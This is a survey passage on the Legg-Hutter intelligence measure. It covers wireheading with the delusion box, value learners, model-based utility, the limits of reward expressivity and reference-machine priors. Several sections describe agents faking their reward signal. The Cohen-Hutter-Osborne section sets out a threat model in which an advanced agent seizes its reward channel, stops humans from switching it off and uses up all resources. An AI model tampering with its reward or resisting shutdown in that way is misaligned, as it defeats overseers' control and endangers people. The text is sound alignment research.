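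The argument about the prediction-seeking agent depends on how fast the agent learns. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses by weight. If worlds with a delusion box together have a thousandth of the prior weight, the agent needs about ten mistakes to conclude that it lives in one. Learning exactly how the greenhouse works could take about 500 mistakes if its shortest description is 500 bits long. The agent therefore discovers the box first. It can then program the box to show a blank picture at every step and predict each one correctly.

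The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, so it looks for percepts that it cannot predict. It can predict what its own program will make the box display, so the display would not rule out any of the worlds that contain a box. The agent has to let the real pictures through to learn which of these worlds it is in. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows how its environment will respond, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They present all four results as "statements" with supporting arguments, which are less rigorous than theorems with proofs.

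The reward-seeking agent has to falsify only one number, so it can keep watching the greenhouse, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the pictures and can no longer see it. This difference matters once something in the world can alter or delete the agent. Ring and Orseau argue that the reward-seeking agent then behaves like one whose only purpose is to survive.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is an odd recommendation for anyone who wants the agent to do a particular task. An agent that seeks unpredictable percepts could spend all its time listening to a Geiger counter, because no theory predicts the individual clicks. It also does badly on the reward-based scores. If its prior gives each environment the same weight as the one with the opposite rewards, reversing the sign of every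 reward does not change what the agent can learn, so its actions stay the same. Alexander and Hutter's symmetric score for such an agent is exactly 0.

### How the box affects the Legg-Hutter score

The Legg-Hutter score can include a greenhouse with a delusion box among its environments, as long as something limits the total reward to 1. For example, the largest reward the box can report in cycle k might be 2⁻ᵏ. An agent that always uses the box to report the largest reward then has a value of 1, so it ranks above an agent that gardens without falsifying its reward and earns 70% of the maximum, for a value of 0.7.

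The formula cannot reverse this ranking, because it treats an environment only as a rule that gives the probability of each percept. In one case, pulling a lever waters a plant, and an accurate sensor then reports a reward of 1. In another, pulling the lever makes the sensor report 1 whatever happens to the plant. If the agent's observations are the same in both cases, the formalism treats them as a single environment. The score therefore cannot distinguish an agent that achieves a goal from one that only produces the reward signal for it.

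Once an agent has found the box, its gardening skill no longer affects its value, so a brilliant gardener and a hopeless one can both receive nearly the full reward. Ring and Orseau remark that, from its own perspective, an agent that takes such a shortcut is just doing its job. A defender of the score could also answer that reward was the agent's goal all along, and that finding a hidden way to control it takes ability, but the tester wanted to know how well the agent can look after plants.

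Legg and Hutter discussed this danger in 2007, when they answered the objection that the real universe does not cap anyone's total reward. They replied that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. In humans this interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot, so perhaps it belongs inside the agent. But a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards would give itself the maximum all the time, which would make the framework meaningless. They compared this to people taking drugs. They conceded here that it would be more accurate to have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly.

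Legg and Hutter still folded the goal system into the environment, because their definition needed only a limit on total reward, which they could impose on the environment directly. This simplification is harmless if the agent cannot interfere with the goal system, because the environment and goal system together are still a rule that produces percepts.

The cost appears when the agent can interfere. Write sₖ for the true state of the world in cycle k and g(sₖ) for the reward that a correctly working goal system would give. There are then two totals to compare:

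E(g(s₁) + g(s₂) + …) and E(r₁ + r₂ + …)

With a photograph in front of the camera, the total on the left is close to zero and the total on the right is close to its maximum. Legg and Hutter's formula contains only the total on the right. A definition that used the total on the left would need environments with states as well as percepts, and somebody would have to choose g for each environment. Even then, the goal system in a real greenhouse would be a camera and a computer that the agent might be able to reach.

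### Learning which goal is right

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this does not match human goals. Dewey instead proposed a value learner, an agent that treats its goal as something to find out. *Value Learning*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that the designers give this agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given the history so far.

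To choose an action, the agent considers every possible future. It weights each future by how likely the action is to bring it about, and judges it by the utility functions that would be probable if that future came to pass. The value of taking action a after history h is

Σ P(h′ | h, a) · [ Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′) ]

The outer sum runs over complete future histories h′ and the inner sum over utility functions U. In the greenhouse, a high reward would be evidence that the gardener likes what the machine has just done. If the machine forged the reward, its history would include the forgery, so the reward should not count as evidence of what the gardener likes.

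Whether it counts for nothing depends on P(U | h′), which somebody has to specify. *Value learners and wireheading*, also on LessWrong, gives the example of a drone that should bring a sandwich to its customer, who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose deliveries to the home always succeed and deliveries to the workplace succeed half the time. A drone that first finds out where the customer is succeeds 75% of the time. But suppose the drone can also write "at home" in the location log from which it learns. If P(U | h′) treats the log as accurate, the drone can write the entry, fly to the house and expect a utility of 1. If P(U | h′) accounts for the forgery, the customer is still only 50% likely to be at home, so the same plan has an expected utility of 0.5.

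A better rule for evidence would not stop the drone from phoning the customer and persuading them to go home, since the log would then be correct. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values have a motive to influence what they learn, and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

Bill Hibbard's remedy gives the agent a goal about the world from the start. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) introduces it with the example of his dogs. He cannot see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as they are in his mental model of the world, which he has built from past observations. Deluding himself would make the model worse and would not help the dogs.

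His agent computes utility in two steps. It first finds the program q₀ that best explains its history, with a preference for short programs:

q₀ = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−length of q)

It then uses this program to infer the hidden states of the world. If z is a possible history of those states, the utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

The sum runs over all possible z, and u(h, z) is how good the world would be if z were true. In the greenhouse, z would include the health of the plants. A machine that had hung up a photograph would remember doing so, and its model would predict that the picture no longer gives information about the plants.

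One of Hibbard's examples has a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At each step the agent bets on the next value, and a correct bet gives a utility of 1. The agent normally observes the variable, but it can set its observation to any value. If it leaves its observations unaltered, it knows the next value three times out of four and has to guess the fourth time, so its utility averages 0.875. If it always alters them, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. If utility depended on matching the observation instead of the variable, altering the observation would be the best policy.

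| A bet is correct if it matches | Average with honest observations | Average with forged observations |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard demonstrates this in two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The agent avoids the box because it needs fresh observations to keep its estimates accurate. If the world is deterministic and the agent already has an accurate model, it gains nothing from further observations and no longer has this reason to avoid the box. The agent also depends on having a good model, and no known algorithm finds the best program q₀. In a note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than wireheading, such as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

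A more serious difficulty for a definition of intelligence is that the designers must describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. One of Hibbard's example goals is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent has to find what corresponds to John Smith and to his health in its model, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. If the designers specify healthy tomatoes with a set of pictures, the closest match might be the photograph in front of the camera. Hibbard accepts that his approach cannot work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work in the physical world, which designers know a good deal about. The Legg-Hutter score, however, averages over all computable environments, and most of them don't contain the things these goals refer to.

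### Would an advanced agent tamper with its reward?

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough to consider the box sufficiently likely. Eleven years later, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would find its own way to tamper with its reward. They concluded that an agent that learns about its goal from observations can never rule out that the goal is the message it observes.

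Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in their Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera saw, and both explanations fit all the data so far. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it will discard the idea that the box determines its reward and focus on what the camera sees.

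Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents built to plan differently; Cohen has designed one |
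| It does not start with a very strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Experiments are cheap | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available plan would give it secure control of the reward | Agents with very few possible actions |
| It can beat less capable agents, including humans, in a contest that it is possible to win | Agents only slightly more capable than humans |

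Whether the agent runs the test depends jointly on the assumptions about planning, bias and lost reward. Suppose the agent earns 0.7 per step by doing its job and could earn 1 by controlling the camera if its reward depends on the camera. It gives this explanation a probability of only 1%, and testing it means losing one step's reward. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for each later step, so the test is worthwhile if more than about 233 steps remain. An agent that plans five steps ahead would not run the test, but one that plans a thousand steps ahead would.

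The last two assumptions make tampering catastrophic. If the agent merely covered the camera, people would notice and switch it off, so it would have to stop them first. Even if it was already 99.9999% sure of its reward, it could always use more energy to reduce the chance that an asteroid or a human damages the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would leave no energy for people to live on. By contrast, Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) suggested that a reward maximiser might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Cohen's agent does need to understand the camera and the computer it runs on, and his first assumption is in effect that an advanced agent would.

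One proposed solution is to teach the agent that rewards obtained by tampering do not count. The designers could put paper in front of the camera during training and press a button to mark the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen answers that the agent could then adopt the explanation that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He allows that many such measures might make this kind of explanation too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and he would like others to study the idea.

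Another reply, from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that training on reward strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, but the resulting system need not care about reward or even have a concept of it. The interviewers compare this to breeding from the best-behaved dog in each litter, which may produce obedient dogs that have never had a treat. Cohen answers that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can tamper with that observation. He also doubts that a system could become far better than any human at maximising reward without trying to.

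Cohen's answer is convincing for agents that must work out a new goal from feedback, but less so for systems that finished learning their goals in training. The Legg-Hutter definition concerns the first kind, since each environment presents a new task and only the reward indicates what it is. Turner's point does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI maximises reward by definition.

Dewey's value learner also has to infer its goal from observations, so Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to it unless its designers give it a strong initial bias towards the right interpretation. The argument applies less to Hibbard's agent, because its designers specify the goal in terms of things in the world. But this builds the goal into the agent, an approach Legg and Hutter rejected because it limits each agent to one goal.

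## Goals that a reward signal cannot express

A reward signal may fail to express a goal even if no agent can tamper with the signal. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but their formula measures how much reward an agent collects. The two match only if every goal a person might set an agent can be expressed as a reward signal.

### The reward hypothesis

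Sutton claimed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. This became known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that if one accepts both this hypothesis and McCarthy's definition of intelligence in terms of achieving goals, then anyone who fully solved reinforcement learning would have built artificial intelligence.

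In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce knowledge, learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and even general intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim is too vague to mean much. Even if the claim is true, the reward hypothesis could be false, because an agent might learn to see and speak by maximising one reward, then use these abilities for a goal that no reward expresses.

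In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that intelligent agents maximise reward but deny that one number is sufficient. They concede that a single number could produce learning, imitation and basic language, but argue that social intelligence and the subtler uses of language require an agent to balance several aims, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. Animals likewise have separate drives, including hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues think one signal could not combine these, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for days.

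They also point out that a weighted sum of two aims can miss a good compromise. Suppose plan A scores 10 on the first aim and 0 on the second, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 4 on both. Plan C's weighted average is 4 whatever the weights, and either A or B always gets at least 5, so C never ranks first. But someone who wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible would choose C.

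Weighted sums cause this problem, and a single reward can avoid it by combining the scores differently. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would make the third plan best. A single reward could also penalise pain at once and hunger only after a day without food. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) rejects the reward hypothesis but concedes that having many drives is not enough to refute it. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case when one aim takes absolute priority over another.

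### Tasks that no state-based reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) made the question precise. In its set-up, Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function for Bob, a learner that maximises reward. Bob's world has finitely many states, and his policy picks one action for each state. Alice knows this world completely, but her reward function must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

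Alice's task can take three forms:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every other policy is unacceptable.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might rate some as excellent, some as good and some as bad, and leave others unranked.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. She might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty.

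A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all earn the same total reward from the starting state and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no reward function can express.

Their main example has two states and two actions, and it can be set in the greenhouse. Suppose a machine visits an east bed and a west bed in turn and plants a row of tomatoes or beans on each visit. The owner wants one bed of each crop but does not mind which crop goes in which bed. Let E be the discounted total reward for what the machine plants in the east bed, and W the same total for the west bed.

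| East bed | West bed | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Beans | Yes | E(tomatoes) + W(beans) |
| Beans | Tomatoes | Yes | E(beans) + W(tomatoes) |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | No | E(tomatoes) + W(tomatoes) |
| Beans | Beans | No | E(beans) + W(beans) |

Beans in the west bed are right only if the east bed has tomatoes, but a Markov reward cannot depend on both beds at once. The two acceptable reward totals therefore add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones, so at least one acceptable total is no higher than an unacceptable one.

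*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal only if one can define the set by listing the allowed actions in each state and accepting every combination. The four planting policies form 15 possible non-empty sets, and nine of them pass this test. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may earn different total rewards as long as all of them earn more than the unacceptable ones. This adds the four sets that exclude just one policy. For example, a reward of 1 for each bed of tomatoes and 0 for each bed of beans gives the all-beans policy a lower total than the other three. The owner's task fails under both standards.

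Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. For each policy π it considers, it calculates ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times that Bob can expect to take action a in state s. The policy's value is then

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) · R(s, a)

Linear programming can solve for the rewards R(s, a) because they appear only in sums. The algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have equal values and to beat, by a margin ε, every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. Comparing against these neighbours is enough, because Bob could improve any other unacceptable policy one state at a time until he reached the best policy, and he would pass through one of the neighbours on the way. The algorithm then makes ε as large as possible. In the greenhouse, adding the two inequalities gives ε ≤ 0, so no reward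 function works.

To measure how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings. Their default world had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express was higher under the looser standard and fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

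A world with four states and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 policies. Under the general rule, if Bob can reach every state, a reward signal can make two policies equally good and better than all others only if they differ in a single state. Any given policy differs in a single state from eight of the other 80, so a random pair meets this condition 10% of the time. But people rarely want two random policies, so this does not show how often reward fails to express practical goals.

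### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Legg and Hutter do not require rewards to be Markov. Their environments can base each reward on everything that has happened so far, so the owner can reward the machine whenever it plants a different crop from the last one. Under this rule, which is the same as in Legg and Hutter's up-and-down environment, only the two acceptable policies earn rewards. The owner could also keep the reward Markov by including the last crop in the state.

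This limits how far the negative results apply to the Legg-Hutter score. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* claims to disprove the hypothesis, but its proofs concern Markov rewards. Engineers often make rewards depend on history with "reward machines", which track progress on a task using finite memory. Such a machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot check whether a field has equal numbers of tomato and bean plants if the field can be any size. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that require such counting. Legg and Hutter need no extension, since their environments can use any program to calculate rewards.

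Abel and colleagues also describe a task that Alice can express with a reward function in each of two worlds separately, but not with one reward function for both. This result, too, is a weaker objection to the Legg-Hutter score, because the rewards there are part of the environment and a tester can use a different reward function for each world.

A reward signal still cannot express a goal about what a machine would do in a situation it never encounters. Suppose a machine never goes to the north bed, but its owner will accept it only if it would plant beans there. A machine that would plant tomatoes there produces the same history, so every reward signal gives both machines the same reward. Legg and Hutter could answer that the machine does go to the north bed in other environments, so the average over environments includes a test of what it plants there, although no single environment expresses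 the owner's goal.

### Five axioms for a goal

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which a reward can express a goal. They treated a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over finite histories. The notation A ≿ B means that prospect A is at least as good as B, and pA + (1−p)C is the prospect that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

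| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Pursue both justice and mercy, with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Prefer A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p between 0 and 1 | Grow as much food as possible within an average limit on water |
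| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, some p makes pA + (1−p)C exactly as good as B | Avoid a fire at any cost |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before A and B multiplies the difference in their worth by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 | Plant one bed of each crop |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s. They proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it orders prospects by their expected utility under some utility function u. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

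A history-dependent reward then follows almost at once. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, the reward can be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility, so an agent that maximises their expected total also maximises expected utility. Goals that satisfy the first four axioms therefore have a reward function, at least over any fixed number of steps, although calculating it may require a complete memory of the past.

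The fifth axiom is necessary only if the reward must be Markov. It is equivalent to

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Since γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can shrink the difference between A and B but cannot reverse it. In the greenhouse, beans are better for the west bed when the east bed has tomatoes and worse when it has beans. The owner's goal breaks the fifth axiom but can satisfy the other four, so a history-dependent reward can express it.

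The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often break the first four axioms too. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so irrational behaviour does not prove that the goal is irrational.

The theorem determines u except for its scale and starting point. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ranking. The Legg-Hutter score depends on more than this meaning because it adds up the numbers themselves. If two environments set the same goal but one gives half as much reward, success in that one adds half as much to the agent's value.

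### Strict priorities

An owner might tell the greenhouse machine to avoid a fire at any cost and, subject to that, to grow as much as possible. Suppose a good harvest gives a reward of 1, no harvest gives 0 and a fire gives −M. The machine then accepts a risk p of fire for the sake of a harvest whenever

(1 − p) − pM > 0, or p < 1/(1 + M)

If M is a million, the agent accepts risks of just under one in a million. A larger M lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. The goal breaks Continuity because no mixture of a harvest and a fire is as good as having neither. A mixture with any chance of fire is worse than having neither, and a certain harvest is better.

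The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without Continuity, the other three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms still give a utility, but it is a list of numbers. Two lists are compared like words in a dictionary, with later entries counting only if the earlier ones are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequences of decisions. If avoiding a single kind of disaster takes priority over everything else, two numbers are enough. The first records whether the disaster happened, and the second measures success otherwise.

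They also point out that a single number may be enough for a particular task in a known environment. For example, suppose harvests are worth between 0 and 1, and the fire risks of any two available plans are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. Subtracting slightly more than 1,000 for a fire then gives the same choices as putting fire prevention strictly ahead of harvests. A Legg-Hutter tester can set the penalty separately for each environment. The method fails only where the differences in risk have no lower limit. There, a strict priority may itself be unattractive, because a machine that could always reduce the risk a little by checking the wiring again would never plant anything.

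*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) gives a more general argument. The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough steps of any fixed positive size will eventually pass any given number. Alexander imagines a robot surgeon that can make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. If every significant difference must be at least some fixed positive amount r on the reward scale, the penalties for the mistakes eventually exceed any finite penalty for death, so real-valued rewards cannot represent these preferences.

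This argument depends on the fixed gap r. If the penalties only had to be in the right order, they could be 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the mistakes, and 2 for death. Alexander recognises that numbers can preserve the order in this way, but the differences between successive mistakes then shrink towards zero. If each step is as bad as the first, death must be infinitely worse than any mistake, which breaks Continuity.

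Alexander gives another example to show that a very large number is a poor substitute for infinity. A red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the others. Suppose a designer replaces the infinite reward with a million. After press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would give more than a million in that time. The agent therefore switches to red, although blue is infinitely better. The designer could make the blue rewards grow, but Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the right actions into the reward by hand. Legg and Hutter's framework allows this, but the tester has to work out the right actions in advance.

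To fix this, Alexander suggests telling agents which outcomes are better instead of giving them numbers, or using number systems that include infinite quantities. He also applies the argument to intelligence itself. If there were an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another agent significantly above them all, no real-valued measure could show every significant difference. Υ would fail even without that last agent, because its scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the differences in any endless series of rising scores must shrink towards zero.

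### Averages and attitudes to risk

Strict priorities violate only Continuity, but some goals also violate Independence. Suppose the greenhouse machine must choose one crop for the season. A thirsty crop yields one unit of food and uses a tonne more water than the allowance. A hardy crop yields no food and uses a tonne less than the allowance. The owner wants as much food as possible, as long as expected water use stays within the allowance. The best policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected yield of 1/2 and uses exactly the allowance on average.

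No reward signal can make the coin toss the only best policy. The coin toss's value is the average of the two crops' values, so it cannot be higher than both. For the same reason, no reward signal can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. Both limits still hold if the reward depends on the history.

Bowling and colleagues analyse a similar goal with a limit on an expected total, and conclude that it breaks both Independence and Continuity. In the greenhouse, the owner prefers the hardy crop to the thirsty one because only the hardy crop stays within the allowance. Mixing each option equally with the hardy crop leaves the hardy crop unchanged but turns the thirsty crop into the coin toss, which the owner prefers to the hardy crop. Independence does not allow this reversal. Continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and the thirsty crop to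 be exactly as good as the hardy crop, but none is, because adding any chance of the thirsty crop to the coin toss breaks the limit.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* argues that biological goals have this form because organisms must meet minimum requirements. The argument works only if these requirements apply to averages. But an animal that starves this winter is not helped by a strategy that provides enough food in an average winter. A minimum that applies to actual outcomes is compatible with all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because a utility function can give starvation a low value.

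A reward signal can also express ordinary caution. If each extra unit of food matters less than the one before, the utility might be the square root of the total harvest, and the reward could be the change in this square root. Abel and Ho mention work by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) that adds the running total to the agent's state, which allows goals such as keeping the total within a range.

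An aversion to variance itself is harder to express as a reward. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses another 0 or 1. Suppose it ranks policies by the average total minus three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2 with equal probability, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what chance gave it, its total is always 1, which scores 1. So if it first receives 1, it should then choose 0.

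Bowling and colleagues trace this case to the fifth axiom and solve it by adding the first payment to the state, which lets the designer reward the opposite choice. But if the first payment were certain to be 1, the agent should take the second as well, because a sure 2 scores higher than a sure 1. The history is the same in both cases and only what might have happened differs, so no single rule that bases rewards on the history can cover both, although a Legg-Hutter tester could write a separate environment for each. The ranking breaks Independence because it puts a sure 2 above a sure 1 but a sure 1 above an even chance of 1 or 2.

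### Goals about the infinite future

The five axioms apply to finite histories, but Legg and Hutter's agents never stop. To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho call this a natural choice but only one of several.

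Some goals do not fit this assumption. Suppose the goal is that the greenhouse never permanently stops producing tomatoes. Gaps of any finite length are acceptable, and all histories with infinitely many harvests are equally good. Suppose a reward signal could express this goal by giving every successful history a total of 1 and every failed history a total of 0. The machine could grow tomatoes until its running total rises above 2/3, which must happen eventually because growing them forever would bring the total to 1. It could then stop until the running total falls below 1/3, which must also happen because stopping forever would bring the total to 0. If it repeats this cycle forever, it harvests infinitely many tomatoes, but its running total never settles at 1, so no such reward signal exists.

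This goal need not break any of the five axioms, because they apply only to rankings of finite histories, and no finite history determines whether the machine succeeds. A reward of 2⁻ᵏ for each harvest in cycle k would lead the machine to harvest as often as possible, and so to succeed if it can. But it would rank other policies wrongly. A machine that harvests once in the first cycle and then stops would get 1/2, while one that starts in the third cycle and never stops would get only 1/4.

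Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward also excludes some long-run goals that Bowling and colleagues can express. Suppose one machine keeps the plants healthy on 90% of days for ever, and another manages 50%. With a reward of 1 per healthy day, the first machine's running total is eventually always higher, which is enough for Bowling and colleagues to rank it higher. Legg and Hutter limit total reward to 1, so the daily rewards have to shrink. The first few years can then outweigh everything after them, and a machine that starts well and then neglects the plants for ever may have a higher value than the first machine. Continuous utilities, such as those in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also give events less influence the further in the future they are.

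## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

The Legg-Hutter score would depend on the reference machine even if every reward signal conveyed its goal perfectly, because the machine determines how much weight each environment gets. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among natural machines to matter little for highly capable agents, but Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can move AIXI from the top of the scale almost to the bottom.

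### The dogmatic prior

AIXI uses a universal prior, which gives every environment a positive weight. Averaging the environments' probabilities with these weights produces a single environment, called the mixture and written ξ. AIXI is the agent that acts optimally in ξ.

Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π, however foolish, such as always pressing the down button. They then define an environment ν with two rules:

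- As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ.
- Once the agent takes any other action, ν pays a reward of 0 at that step and at every later one.

They combine ν with the old mixture to make a new one, where ε is a small positive number:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Every environment still has some positive weight, so ξ′ also comes from a universal prior. (Leike and Hutter's class of environments is slightly wider than Legg and Hutter's and includes ξ itself. In the narrower class, one could give every ordinary environment its own punishing copy instead.)

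ν now has a share of 1/(1 + ε) of the agent's belief, and ξ has the remaining ε/(1 + ε). These shares never change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ then make exactly the same predictions. The table shows the agent's choice when ε = 0.1. V is the reward it expects from following π from now on, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

| Hypothesis | Share of belief | Value of following π | Value of deviating |
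|---|---|---|---|
| ν | 0.909 | V | 0 |
| ξ | 0.091 | V | At most 1 |
| Both together | 1 | V | At most 0.091 |

If V is above 0.1, following π is worth more than 0.1 and deviating is worth at most about 0.091, so AIXI follows π. Suppose π always presses down and earns 0.3, while pressing up would earn the full reward forever. AIXI with this prior never presses up, so it never discovers the larger reward. It would consider pressing up only if the expected reward from pressing down became very low.

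Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology out of fear of "hell", their name for a reward of 0 forever. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about π also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than it would do by tossing a coin.

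They also construct an indifference prior for an agent that cares only about its first m rewards and has two possible actions. The new machine reads m extra bits before each program, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so both actions have the same expected results. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's choice depends only on how it breaks ties.

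### What this does to the score

An agent's Legg-Hutter score equals its value in the mixture ξ. A different reference machine gives a different mixture, which affects the score in three ways.

First, some versions of AIXI are optimal under their own prior but score close to the minimum under the original one. Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy such a policy until the remaining rewards are too small to matter.

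Second, a tester can leave AIXI alone and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press down. Let ν now be an environment that pays 0 for ever if the first action is down and 1 for ever if it is anything else. The tester gives this heaven-and-hell environment a weight of 1 − ε and scales the old mixture down to ε. The new scores are

Υ′(AIXI) = (1 − ε) · 0 + ε · Υ(AIXI) ≤ ε

Υ′(any agent that starts with up) = (1 − ε) · 1 + ε · Υ(that agent) ≥ 1 − ε

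With ε = 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that always presses up scores at least 0.99. No program can compute AIXI's whole policy, but the heaven-and-hell environment needs only AIXI's first action, so a short program can implement it.

Third, any computable policy can score close to the maximum. On a machine whose prior is dogmatic about π, AIXI has the highest score by definition and behaves almost exactly like π, so π scores almost as high. Leike and Hutter point out that this is true even of a policy that does nothing.

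Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that a reference machine can favour any single environment. On his machine, the one-bit program "1" computes the chosen environment, and all other environments need programs that begin with a long run of zeros. With ten or more zeros, an agent's score is half its value in the chosen environment, plus less than 0.001 from all the others combined. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue ranks near the top, though it scores badly under an ordinary reference machine.

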